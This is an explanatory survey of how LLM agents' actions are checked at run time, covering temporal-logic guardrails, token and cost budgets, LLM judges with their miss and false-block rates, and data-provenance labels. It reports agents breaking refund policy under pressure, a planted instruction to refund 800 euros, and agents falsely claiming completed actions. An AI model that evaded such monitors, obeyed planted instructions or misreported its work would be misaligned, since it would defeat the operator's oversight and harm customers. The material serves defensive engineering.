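In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe Agent-C, a system they tested partly on a customer-service agent much like the retailer's. Agent-C checks a call in five steps while the model is still producing it.

1. **Writing the rule.** The main form is "before". It names the call to guard, a call that must have come earlier, and conditions that connect the two. To guard the reading of an order, the earlier call is a search for the customer by email address. The conditions are that the search succeeded, that the order exists, and that it belongs to the customer whom the search returned.

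2. **Translating it into logic.** The software turns the rule into a formula about positions in the trace. Simplified, it reads

   ∀*t* (*tool*<sub>*t*</sub> = *read_order* → ∃*t′* < *t* (*tool*<sub>*t′*</sub> = *find_customer* ∧ *output*<sub>*t′*</sub> = *owner*<sub>*t*</sub>))

   where ∃ means "there is". For every position at which the agent reads an order, there must be an earlier position at which it found that order's owner.

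3. **Adding the facts.** The software adds the calls and results so far, followed by the proposed call. It also queries the tool state, meaning the data held by the tools themselves, such as the owner of an order or the card used to pay for it. The tools' developers have to supply read-only functions for these queries.

4. **Running the solver.** An SMT solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Agent-C uses one called Z3 to find out whether any continuation of the trace, with the proposed call included, could satisfy the rules. If none could, the call is non-compliant.

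5. **Generating another call.** Agent-C discards a non-compliant call before it runs, and the model produces a new one. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C records an error message, which becomes part of the model's input at the next step.

If the agent tries to read the kettle order before finding the customer, the solver can satisfy the formula only if the earlier calls include a customer search. The record contains no such search, and a later one would not count, so Agent-C rejects the call.

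A rule that requires something to happen *after* an action can't be fully checked at the time of the action. If a confirmation email must follow every refund, the refund passes because the solver can always find a continuation that includes the email. Agent-C therefore checks again when the model tries to end the session, this time with a marker that rules out further calls.

How Agent-C regenerates a rejected call depends on its access to the model. With an open-weight model, which the operator can run directly, Agent-C can delete just the rejected call and continue from there. Commercial providers don't expose the next-token probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to submit the whole prompt again. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025. When Agent-C deleted just the rejected call, the agent succeeded in 42% of the ordinary retail tasks,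 compared with 37% when it submitted the prompt again, and used fewer tokens.

Agent-C can query the tool state to enforce rules that a record of calls alone can't support. One retail policy permits refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. In one test, a simulated customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though the policy was in its instructions. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human. The check assumes that no other process changes the data while Agent-C is using it, which a shop with a busy order database would have to ensure.

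### What Agent-C achieved

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which another language model plays the customer. They used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and added 17 adversarial tasks to each domain in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Agent-C raised conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent kept to the rules, from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Both models date from the second half of 2025, and newer ones may have higher conformance without Agent-C.

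The starting figures combine very different situations. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules 93% of the time on ordinary retail tasks, 70% on ordinary airline tasks, and 24% on adversarial retail tasks.

Conformance is measured against the written rules, and Agent-C rejects any call that would break them, so the 100% is less impressive than it looks. Mistranslating a policy or forgetting to write it down wouldn't lower the score. The results for harm are more independent, since the researchers listed the malicious sequences of calls by hand. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful goal in 29% of the adversarial retail tasks without Agent-C and in none with it.

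With Agent-C, utility on ordinary tasks also rose, from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5, according to the 2026 conference abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. The abstract of the 2025 version gives higher figures, which don't match the detailed results for the two domains. Utility counts a task only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule, so part of the gain may come from tasks that the agents could already complete, but only by breaking one.

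Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with other guardrails on open models. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, also from 2025, on the ordinary retail tasks:

| Guardrail | Conformance | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 26% |
| DynaGuard, a judge that reads the policy in English | 77% | 10% |
| AgentSpec | 84% | 37% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53% |

On the airline tasks, AgentSpec had higher utility than Agent-C (39% versus 36%). Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules, and AgentSpec's developers might have achieved better results with it.

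Agent-C also took longer. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 seconds without a guardrail and 409 with AgentSpec. AgentSpec's conditions take only milliseconds to evaluate, so most of its extra time probably came from what the agents did after a rejection rather than from the checks themselves.

### Contracts, advice and warnings

More recent systems try to reduce the work of checking or to help the agent find a permitted way to continue. In ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues write rules as contracts, each with an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee about the agent's behaviour. For example, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee might be that the agent refunds no more than the authorised amount. If the service sends invalid data, the report records a failed assumption rather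 than a violation by the agent.

ContrAgent keeps a formula describing what the rest of the run must satisfy and simplifies it after every event, so it needs no solver query or search through the trace at each call. Before the customer lookup, the remaining formula is "no order may be read until the customer is identified". After the lookup, nothing remains to check, and the formula simplifies to "true". If the formula simplifies to "false", the run has broken the contract. The time per check doesn't depend on the length of the trace, and the median was about 0.1 milliseconds with 38 to 65 contracts loaded. However, the formula may simplify to "false" later than the moment a violation becomes unavoidable.

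Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, which contains customer-service tasks that a written procedure either permits or forbids. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, on 40 tasks in each of seven domains:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A language model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
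| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Most of the safety gained from prompting and judging came with a loss of legitimate work, whereas the contracts reduced legitimate work very little. SOPBench favours formal rules, though, because it already supplies each procedure as structured constraints. The retailer's staff handbook would probably be harder to translate into formal rules.

Blocking a call doesn't show the agent what to do instead, and Anand and colleagues found that an agent may keep attempting blocked calls and never finish. Their system, MENTOR, prepares advice by treating the task as a game on a finite graph, in which the agent's moves are tool calls and the environment's moves are the results. Before deployment, an algorithm marks the calls that break a rule or make a later violation unavoidable, and those that bring an unfinished duty closer to completion. If the customer-service agent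 tried to read the order too early, MENTOR could block the call and advise looking up the customer first. MENTOR also treats ending the task as a call and blocks it while a duty remains open.

In tests across eight domains, MENTOR raised the compliance of small open models above that of unguarded commercial ones. The graph gives exact answers, but a language model converts the task and some tool results into events, so the verdict can be wrong if the model misreads a result.

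*AgentLTL* tested a milder response, in which a monitor checks the trace before each call and blocks a violating call with a warning, but lets it through if the model repeats it with the same arguments. This improved compliance in five of seven open models, while two of the stronger ones did slightly worse. A stricter setting, which ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule, gave the worst results for four of the seven. The tasks were artificial, with tools named "tool_a" and "tool_b", but every model was weakest on the overall order of calls, which supports checking that order separately.

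If developers lay out an agent's workflow as a graph, they can check some rules about order before anyone runs it. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) restricts its language to seven forms of rule, each of which compiles to a finite-state machine. Developers can use the same machine to check every path through the graph before deployment and the actual events afterwards. All 15 rules that the researchers wrote fitted the seven forms, though a retailer might well need others. An agent that freely chooses its next call has no such graph, so its rules must be checked at run time.

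The table compares the languages designed for checking calls at run time, along with the metric logic.

| Language | What it can express | What the monitor remembers | Work at each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Conditions on the current action or state; order only through custom code | Nothing, unless custom code uses the history | 1 to 3 ms to evaluate conditions |
| Metric first-order temporal logic, with MonPoly | Past order, matching data and time windows | Earlier values and times that still matter | An update of the stored values; tested on recordings and written logs |
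| Agent-C | Order, matching data, earlier outputs and tool state | The whole trace, as logical facts | A solver query, and regeneration if the call fails |
| AgentLTL | Order, matching data and counts; "eventually" only when the run ends | The trace so far | An evaluation of the rules on the trace so far |
| ContrAgent | Order, counts, amounts and comparisons with stored facts | The simplified formulas, counters and stored facts | About 0.1 ms |
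| MENTOR | Order for each item, limits on arguments and unfinished duties | The current position in the graph | A graph lookup and an argument check; a language model to interpret text |

All of these checks depend on knowing what a call does. A call named "refund" is easy to recognise, but a coding agent can often run any command it likes, and a harmless-looking script may delete files or upload data. *Tether* (2026) records system calls, the requests that running programs make to the operating system, and infers the agent's actions from them. It applies rules that depend on earlier actions, written in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check proofs about the rules. On two sets of coding tasks, counting only runs whose actions it could model, Tether caught every violation and wrongly flagged 2.3% to 5.0% of compliant runs. The retailer would need something similar if it replaced its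 separate refund and lookup tools with one that runs scripts on the order database.

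## How are limits on tokens, money and time set and enforced?

A resource limit applies to a total across events, unlike an ordering rule, which depends on their sequence. Checking the total against the limit is simple arithmetic, but enforcing the limit is harder because some totals are available to the monitor only after the agent has used the resource.

### When the monitor knows the total

Providers charge for language models by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. A model call uses input tokens for everything the model reads, output tokens for what it writes, and often reasoning tokens for intermediate work that the user doesn't see. Operators may limit tokens, calls, rounds of work, time and money.

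| Resource | When the monitor knows the amount | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Calls and rounds | Before the next one starts | The agent stays within the limit |
| Refunds and other payments | Before the call, from its arguments | The agent stays within the limit |
| Time | At any moment | No call starts after the deadline, but one already in progress may run over |
| Tokens | After the model call ends | No call starts once the total reaches the limit, but the last one may overshoot |
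| Cost of model calls | After the call, from tokens and prices | The same as for tokens, unless the software reserves the cost in advance |

Token limits are hard to enforce exactly because, as *Agent Contracts* explains, the full count generally arrives when the model call ends, even if the provider sends the text piece by piece. The retailer can therefore enforce a cap on refunds more exactly than a cap on its model bill.

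### Limits in the prompt and limits outside the model

The easiest way to set a token limit is to state it in the prompt, but models often exceed it. *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes a model that produced 157 tokens when its budget was 10, nearly twice as many as when its budget was 50. The paper calls this effect "token elasticity". Newer models may keep to a budget better, but an instruction in the prompt doesn't stop a model from generating more text, and the model has to estimate how much work remains.

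Researchers now try to give agents better information about their budgets. According to the prompt in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the agent will get an update after every step on how many tokens it has left. *BAGEN* (2026) asks agents partway through a task whether they can finish within the budget and, if so, how many more tokens they need.

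A soft limit warns the agent or leads it to use fewer resources, for instance by writing shorter answers or running fewer searches. A hard limit ends the run regardless of what the model does, so software outside the model has to enforce it. An operator can use both. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), the agent can look up its remaining time and model budget, and the surrounding software stops the run when either runs out.

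### The seven parts of an agent contract

Qing Ye and Jing Tan, two independent researchers, put both kinds of limit into one framework in *Agent Contracts*. A contract is a tuple *C* = (*I*, *O*, *S*, *R*, *T*, Φ, Ψ):

- ***I*, input:** what the agent receives, such as a customer's message and order number.
- ***O*, output:** the required format and minimum quality of the result.
- ***S*, skills:** the tools and other abilities the agent may use.
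- ***R*, resources:** a limit *b<sub>i</sub>* for each resource *i*.
- ***T*, time:** the starting time *t*<sub>start</sub> and the permitted duration τ.
- **Φ, success criteria:** conditions with weights. The agent succeeds when the weights of the conditions it has met add up to a set threshold.
- **Ψ, termination conditions:** events that end the contract whether or not the agent has succeeded.

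A contract starts as *drafted* and becomes *active* when work begins. It then ends in one of four states: *fulfilled*, *violated* (a resource ran out), *expired* (time ran out) or *terminated* (someone cancelled it). If *c<sub>i</sub>* is the amount of resource *i* used so far, the contract ends when

*c<sub>i</sub>* ≥ *b<sub>i</sub>* for any *i*, or *t* − *t*<sub>start</sub> > τ,

or after a cancellation or an unrecoverable error. One exhausted resource is enough, however much of the others remains.

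If the limit is 50 calls and the 50th completes the task, the run meets the definitions of both "fulfilled" and "violated", so a developer has to decide which to check first.

To show how close a run is to its nearest limit, the framework defines

utilisation(*t*) = max( (*t* − *t*<sub>start</sub>) / τ, max<sub>*i*</sub> *c<sub>i</sub>* / *b<sub>i</sub>* ).

Suppose the retailer allows 100,000 tokens, 50 calls and 300 seconds for a difficult complaint. After 60 seconds, the agent has used 42,000 tokens and made 45 calls. It has therefore used 0.42 of its tokens, 0.90 of its calls and 0.20 of its time. Utilisation is the largest of these ratios, 0.90. A monitor that warns at 0.8 would have warned at the 40th call, leaving the agent ten calls to hand the case to an employee.

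However, utilisation doesn't predict the size of the next step. If the next model call used 60,000 tokens, the run would go from 42% of its token budget to 102%.

### Reserving the cost before a call

LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets*, the documentation for a service that passes requests to model providers, describes a simple way to enforce a spending cap. The service adds each call's cost to a total after the call and checks that total before the next one. Spending could therefore exceed the cap by as much as the cost of one call. The sample error message reports spending of $5.0032 against a cap of $5.00. A program can prevent most such overshoots by setting aside the highest likely cost before each call and correcting the total afterwards.

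*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tests the reservation method, in which the software makes a generous estimate of each call's cost and refuses the call if the estimate exceeds the remaining budget. In 160 live test runs, no run exceeded its cap and the software wrongly refused no calls. However, the default estimate reserves four to six times the actual cost. For example, if a run has spent $4.90 of its $5.00 cap and the software reserves 25 cents for a 5-cent call, it refuses the call even though the budget would have covered it. Khan's adaptive estimator typically reserves about twice the actual cost and doesn't slow the calls. Counting tokens with a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, brings the estimate close to the actual cost but adds roughly one to two seconds per call.

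Reservation also doesn't fully cover models that reason before they answer, because providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the usual cap on output length doesn't limit. For these models, Khan recommends relying primarily on the provider's controls over reasoning and using the reservation as a backup.

*Agent libOS* (2026) describes software for running agents. The software also reserves a maximum before each call. If the result of a call is unclear, it charges the whole reservation unless it has a better measurement. If the accounting fails after a call, the software can't undo the call's outside effects, such as the retailer's refund to a customer's card.

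### Dividing a budget among agents

An agent that delegates work must also pass on part of its budget. The conservation rule in *Agent Contracts* requires that all agents together use no more than the parent budget *B*, for every resource:

Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *c<sub>j</sub>* ≤ *B*.

The parent gives each agent *j* a budget *b<sub>j</sub>*, so that the budgets add up to no more than the overall limit *B*. The parent usually keeps 10–15% in reserve, and an agent that finishes early returns what it hasn't used.

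Suppose the retailer adds a third agent to write emails and gives the three a parent budget of 100,000 tokens. It keeps 10,000 in reserve and allocates 30,000 to the customer-service agent, 40,000 to the billing agent and 20,000 to the email agent. The customer-service agent uses 18,000 tokens and returns the other 12,000. The billing agent's last model call is unexpectedly long and takes its total to 56,000, so the monitor halts it 16,000 over its limit. The reserve is now 10,000 + 12,000 − 16,000 = 6,000 tokens. The email agent can still use its full 20,000 without taking the three agents over 100,000.

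If the customer-service agent had used all of its 30,000 tokens, the reserve would have fallen to −6,000. Unless the parent then cut the email agent's budget to 14,000, total use could have reached 106,000. Even with a correct allocation, the agents' combined use can exceed the parent budget, because an agent can overshoot its own share before the monitor halts it.

Agents that share a limit can exceed it when they draw on it at the same time. If 5,000 tokens remain, two agents may each see that 4,000 are available and together use 8,000. Khan found this pattern in 11 reported incidents. When Khan reproduced it, a version without safeguards overspent in all 30 runs, while three versions with safeguards, including an ordinary counter that only one agent can update at a time, never did. Khan's own solution uses Rust, whose compiler rejects a program in which two agents hold the same budget.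 For a single agent, a four-line Python counter kept to the cap just as well. Agents can also block one another while each waits for the other to release a shared resource, which is a separate coordination problem.

### What the four experiments found

Ye and Tan tested their framework in four experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, small models from 2025.

| Experiment | Size | Comparison | Result |
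|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and reviewing code | 70 problems, each run twice | At most 50,000 tokens and 3 rounds, against no token limit and 6 rounds | 90% fewer tokens; success 53%, against 60% |
| Research by three agents | 50 topics | Budgets and tool limits, against none | No allocation above the parent budget |
| Logic puzzles | 50 puzzles | No extended reasoning and 30 seconds, up to medium reasoning and 90 seconds | Success rose from 70% to 86% |
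| Crisis messages | 24 scenarios | A quality threshold and a limit on rounds, against neither | 23% fewer tokens; no significant difference in quality |

It is unclear from the experiment which part of the contract produced the 90% saving, because the contracted agents had fewer rounds and also received prompts about their budget. They used about 3,500 tokens on average, so the 50,000-token limit can rarely have stopped them. The contracts may also have reduced the number of problems solved. The agents solved 37 problems with contracts and 42 without. This difference was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

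In the research experiment, "no violations" refers to the budgets as allocated. One agent used 56,000 tokens against a budget of 40,000 before the monitor halted it. Quality varied much less with contracts, partly because one run without them went disastrously. The puzzle experiment changed the reasoning effort and the time limit together, and 26% of the fastest runs timed out, so it doesn't separate the two effects. In the crisis experiment, one agent without a contract kept evaluating its own drafts and never submitted a message. Overall, the experiments are better evidence that limits protect against rare, very expensive runs than that they save any particular percentage.

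### Loops that nothing is certain to stop

Such runs also happen outside experiments. *Agent Contracts* describes a case from late 2025 in which two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification, at a cost of $47,000. Khan collected 63 confirmed budget overruns from public reports about 21 agent frameworks and related projects. Khan searched specifically for overruns, so the collection shows that they recur across projects but not how common they are.

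In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for infinite agentic loops, which they define as paths that can repeatedly trigger model calls, tool calls or other agents without an effective limit. A loop that ends only when the model stops requesting tools still counts, because nothing guarantees that the model will stop. A limit also has to cover the whole loop. For example, a cap of ten turns on a billing agent doesn't help if another agent can keep restarting it.

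The researchers' program first found 340 suspicious loops by analysing the code without running it. A language model, GPT-5.5, narrowed these to 74, which two of the researchers reviewed independently. They agreed on 94.6% of the cases and settled the rest by discussion. They confirmed 68 loops in 47 projects, or about 0.7% of the projects. This is probably an underestimate, since a check of other tools' findings turned up seven loops that the program had missed. The researchers confirmed only that the code lacked an effective limit, and did not establish whether any of the loops had run out of control.

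Unlimited retries were the most common pattern (17 cases), followed by unlimited tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no turn limit (14). One case was in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA publishes as a template. When the model returned an empty answer, the code added a request for "a real output" to the conversation and called the model again, with no cap on attempts. Each attempt made the conversation longer and therefore more expensive.

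### What frameworks limit by default

Several popular frameworks set a default limit, but it usually counts steps rather than money. LangGraph stops with an error after 25 "super-steps", according to its developer, LangChain. One super-step can include several parts of a workflow running in parallel, so 25 super-steps may involve many more than 25 model calls. A retry loop like NVIDIA's wouldn't advance the count if it ran inside one part of the workflow.

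Google's *Runtime Configuration* lists a default limit of 500 model calls per run for its Agent Development Kit, and a setting of zero or less removes the limit. At 10 cents a call, an agent stuck on one complaint could cost the retailer $50 before the limit stopped it. A 2025 version of OpenAI's Agents SDK had a default limit of 10 turns, according to Tessl's *core agents*, a third-party copy of the documentation.

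Other limits are optional. LangChain's *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* caps model calls only if the developer sets a limit. LiteLLM's dollar cap is also optional, and its counters expire after an hour by default, so the budget might reset many times during a loop that lasted eleven days.

Developers also have to decide what happens when a run reaches its limit. In the forum post *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user of OpenAI's software reports losing the output of a run that hit its turn limit, although some of the work appeared to be complete. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a way to return a prepared final answer instead of an error. That answer would not be enough if the retailer's run stopped after the refund but before the email. An employee would have to see in the trace that the 80 euros had already been refunded, because restarting the case from the beginning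 could pay the customer twice.

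## How are rules against harm checked when they depend on meaning?

A program can check some rules against harm using recorded data alone. To check "refund only to the original payment method", it compares the destination in the refund call with the payment method in the order record. If both fields contain the same card, the refund goes ahead, whatever the customer or the model has written.

The rule "Send no personal information to outsiders" is harder to check. A program can search an email for card numbers and postcodes, but it would pass a message telling a courier that Mrs Novak is in hospital and her sister will take the kettle. A person or a model has to interpret the message to detect that it reveals something about her health. A program can still easily check whether the recipient is an outsider by comparing the address with the retailer's own addresses and the one in the customer's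 account. Splitting such a rule into parts is therefore useful before deciding how to check each one.

### How many rules can fixed checks enforce?

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, counted how many rules against harm fall on each side. Few benchmarks have rules precise enough to check, so they chose τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service such as airline bookings, and CAR-bench, which tests voice assistants in cars. They treated each sentence of the written policies as one candidate rule, which gave 120 candidates from τ²-Bench and 18 from CAR-bench.

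The researchers added a third field with MedAgentBench, which tests assistants that work with medical records. It had no such policy, so they had language models write one. They got 50 rules by describing the assistant and its tools to a model, and another 38 by running an automated hazard analysis, which starts from possible harms and derives rules to prevent them.

The researchers then labelled all 226 candidates by hand. They set aside 100 as out of scope, for example because they only gave information or concerned the wider computer system. They counted each of the other 126 as enforceable if at least one of six kinds of symbolic check could enforce it. The table shows how the six kinds apply to the retailer.

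| Kind of check | Example for the retailer |
|---|---|
| API validation: testing a call's arguments against recorded data | Compare the refund's destination with the card on the order |
| Schema constraint: accepting only output in a fixed format | Reject anything that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the customer |
| Temporal logic | Block all other tools until the customer lookup succeeds |
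| Information flow: restricting where data can go | Keep other customers' records from reaching the agent |
| User confirmation: the software asks, not the model | Show a fixed "Cancel this order?" button before a cancellation |
| Response template: fixed text instead of the model's own | Send a standard refund confirmation with the amount filled in |

Symbolic checks could enforce 93 of 126 rules (74%) across three benchmarks: 42 of 51 in τ²-Bench, 17 of 18 in CAR-bench and 34 of 57 in MedAgentBench. Of the enforceable rules, 88 (95%) needed only API validation, schema constraints, user confirmation or response templates. The other five, all from the medical policy, needed temporal logic or information-flow control.

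The checks can be this simple largely because a company's database already summarises the past. To enforce τ²-Bench's rule against cancelling a flight that the customer has already taken, a program needs the flight's current status, not the conversation history. Templates instead prevent the model from writing anything harmful, so the retailer's standard confirmation can't mention a hospital stay.

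The remaining 26% consists of 33 rules, in which Hong and colleagues found four recurring themes:

- **Persona and style.** A medical assistant should stay neutral and avoid giving medical judgements.
- **No invented information.** The agent should tell customers only what they or the tools have provided.
- **Procedure.** The agent should ask for the customer's details before the trip details. This is a rule about order, but the steps take place in conversation, where no tool call marks them.
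- **Common sense.** The agent shouldn't offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, which leaves open what counts as asking.

Developers can enforce some rules that depend on meaning by rewriting them so that a program can check them. For example, Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". The retailer would avoid a judge's errors, but the rule would wrongly turn away a customer who writes "I want something for my trouble".

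Hong and colleagues consider 74% a lower bound, because other kinds of symbolic check might enforce more rules. But the figure includes ten medical rules that they never turned into working checks because they lacked medical knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug. Without those ten, the share is 66%. The percentage also gives every rule equal weight, though a rule against revealing a diagnosis may matter more than a dozen rules about booking changes.

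### Agents with open-ended tasks

All three benchmarks test domain-specific agents, which have a limited job and a short list of tools. A developer knows what a tool like `cancel_ticket` does and which record to compare it with. A general-purpose agent that can run any command or visit any website has no such list, and its developers can't foresee every task. Hong and colleagues found no benchmark for general-purpose agents with checkable rules that applied across tasks, so we can't infer much about such agents from their 74%.

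*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examines the security rules that developers write for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a file called CLAUDE.md. Yan collected 481 public files and used a language model to pick out 870 security rules, and two practitioners checked a sample. Only about 4–16% of the rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how closely the control had to fit. For example, a permission setting can block the command that publishes a software package, but no built-in setting can enforce "never put customer secrets in logs", because that requires recognising a secret.

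The two percentages measure different things. Hong and colleagues counted any check a developer could program, while Yan counted only controls that needed no extra code. An added scanner could find many secrets, for instance, so the share of coding rules that fixed checks could enforce is probably well above 16%. Nobody has measured that share the way Hong and colleagues did for domain-specific agents.

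### What a judge reads and returns

A judge receives a rule and some part of the trace, and returns a verdict or a score. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of groups of agents, includes a simple one. A small language model reads only the current message or tool call and returns a suspiciousness score *s* between 0 and 1. The software blocks the action when

*s* ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold, 0.5 by default. The judge can make two kinds of error. A miss lets a violation through, and a false block stops an action that broke no rule. Raising τ reduces false blocks and increases misses, while lowering it does the opposite.

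In Claude Code's auto mode, a judge model, rather than the user, decides whether to allow risky actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and errs towards blocking. When it flags an action, the model considers the same material again and reasons before answering. The filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of a set of real actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. With both stages, false blocks fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real calls but misses on only 52 actions, so the 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%.

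Anthropic's judge sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own text so that the agent can't talk the judge into approving an action, and removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a separate agent to approve or deny actions that cross a security boundary. Unlike Anthropic's judge, this judge also reads shortened tool results, and it can look things up for itself, according to *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

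A judge can catch only the faults that show in what it reads. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested judges on a simulated refund desk much like the retailer's by inserting one fault at a time into correct runs. A small open model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply wrongly flagged 33 of 100 correct runs. It couldn't detect a skipped eligibility check, because the reply was the same with or without the check. When the same model read every step and was told to check each one, it caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and flagged none of the correct runs.

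However, that judge did poorly on the replies themselves. Mohammadi added an invented promise or claim to 50 of them, and the judge caught nine. Eight of the nine used the same sentence about an apology voucher. In one run, the judge approved a reply in which the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appeared in the trace. The test used only four invented sentences and a model from 2024, so newer judges may do better. But operators most need a judge to check claims in free text, and Mohammadi's rule checker, which didn't read the replies, caught none of the invented ones.

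*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) reports a similar test on medical records, which found that judges needed the tool results. Six open models examined 416 faulty runs and the correct runs from which Ghafouri made them. When the models saw only the tool calls, they wrongly flagged about 40% of the correct runs, compared with 7% when they also saw the data that the record system returned. Adding the agent's reasoning brought no overall improvement and made misreported medical values harder to catch.

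Anthropic found the opposite for tool results. Its judge was worse at identifying unauthorised actions when it could read both the tool results and the agent's text. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. A judge needs to see the true blood value to recognise a misreported one, whereas whether a user authorised a deletion depends mainly on what the user wrote. The retailer might therefore show its judge the order record when checking an email for false claims, but only the customer's messages when checking whether the customer asked for a cancellation.

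### When violations are rare

Even a judge with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose the retailer's agents make 100,000 calls, of which 100 break a rule. A judge that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of the other calls would raise 95 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 95 | 5 | 100 |
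| Innocent calls | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 flags, or 4.5%, are real. In general, if a fraction *p* of calls are violations, and the judge catches a fraction *r* of these and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, the share of flags that are real is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is small, reducing the false-block rate *f* helps far more than raising the catch rate *r*. In this example, a perfect catch rate would add five real flags, while halving the false-block rate would remove 999 false ones. Ghafouri calculated that 25% of the best judge's warnings would be real if 1% of medical runs contained a fault, and 63% if 5% did.

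If the retailer used Anthropic's two-stage judge and its published error rates held, it would catch 83 of the 100 violations and wrongly flag about 400 other calls, so roughly one flag in six would be correct. This is only a rough guide, since Anthropic measured the rates on coding work.

How much trouble a false flag causes depends on what happens next. An employee who spent one minute on each of the 2,093 flagged calls would need about 35 hours. In Claude Code, a blocked agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to proceed. The software prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The retailer could similarly ask the agent to rewrite a suspicious email, but a rewrite doesn't help a customer whose legitimate refund the judge keeps rejecting.

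### Tracking where data came from

Some questions about meaning become easier to answer when the monitor tracks where data came from. Information-flow control, an established method in computer security, attaches labels to data and restricts where that data may go. *SPA* (2026) applies the method to agents that keep data between requests. It distinguishes confidentiality labels, which keep sensitive data from recipients who aren't allowed to have it, from integrity labels, which keep untrusted data from influencing actions that require trusted input.

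For the retailer, a confidentiality check could work like this:

1. The customer lookup returns Mrs Novak's address. The software labels it as customer data that only Mrs Novak and the billing agent may receive.
2. The agent copies the address into an email to a marketing firm, and the label goes with it.
3. Before the email leaves, the monitor compares the recipient with the permitted recipients and blocks the call.

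The monitor never has to classify an address as personal information, because the retailer did that when it labelled the field. Integrity labels would help with the hidden note that contains an instruction for the billing agent to refund 800 euros. If the refund amount must come from the order record, the monitor can reject an amount that came from an attachment.

Some simple checks are also weak because they ignore provenance. In one example from Hong and colleagues, the agent must supply a user ID when it cancels a ticket, and the software compares this ID with the ticket owner's. The agent could pass this check by copying the owner's ID from the ticket record, without establishing who is in the chat. A stricter check would accept an ID only if it came from a successful login.

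A language model mixes its inputs, so once Mrs Novak's record has entered the model's context, anything the model writes afterwards might depend on that record. If the monitor puts the confidentiality label on all later text, it will block harmless emails. If it labels only exact copies, it will let through a paraphrase such as "the lady near the station".

Researchers have tried several ways around this, and CaMeL is one of the best known. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in agents, explains that CaMeL separates the agent's plan from the outside data it handles. CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may receive it. According to *SPA*, this allows more detailed rules than simple labels do, but the protection depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for every tool.

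*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which reconstructs how data moved through an agent's context, tools and memory, including when the data influenced a decision without appearing in the output. On 400 test scenarios, 92% of the flows it reported were real, and it found 94% of the real ones. Its combined score was 0.93, compared with 0.52 for Fides, a label-based system. The researchers designed the scenarios around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint targets. NeuroTaint also works on recorded runs, so it could alert the retailer to a leak but not stop the email.

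Even rough labels can reduce the number of calls that need a judge. Suppose only 10,000 of the retailer's 100,000 calls send customer data outside the company, and all 100 violations are among them. With the same error rates as before, the judge still catches 95 violations, but it wrongly flags 198 calls instead of 1,998, so nearly a third of its flags are correct. The labels must cover every call that sends customer data out, because the judge never examines a call they miss.

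### Symbolic checks or judges?

The main argument for symbolic checks is that they can rule an action out. Hong and colleagues argue that a judge only makes violations less likely, which may not be enough when one leaked patient database could ruin a company. A customer's moving story might lead a judge to approve a refund to a new card, but it would not affect a symbolic check that compares the two card numbers.

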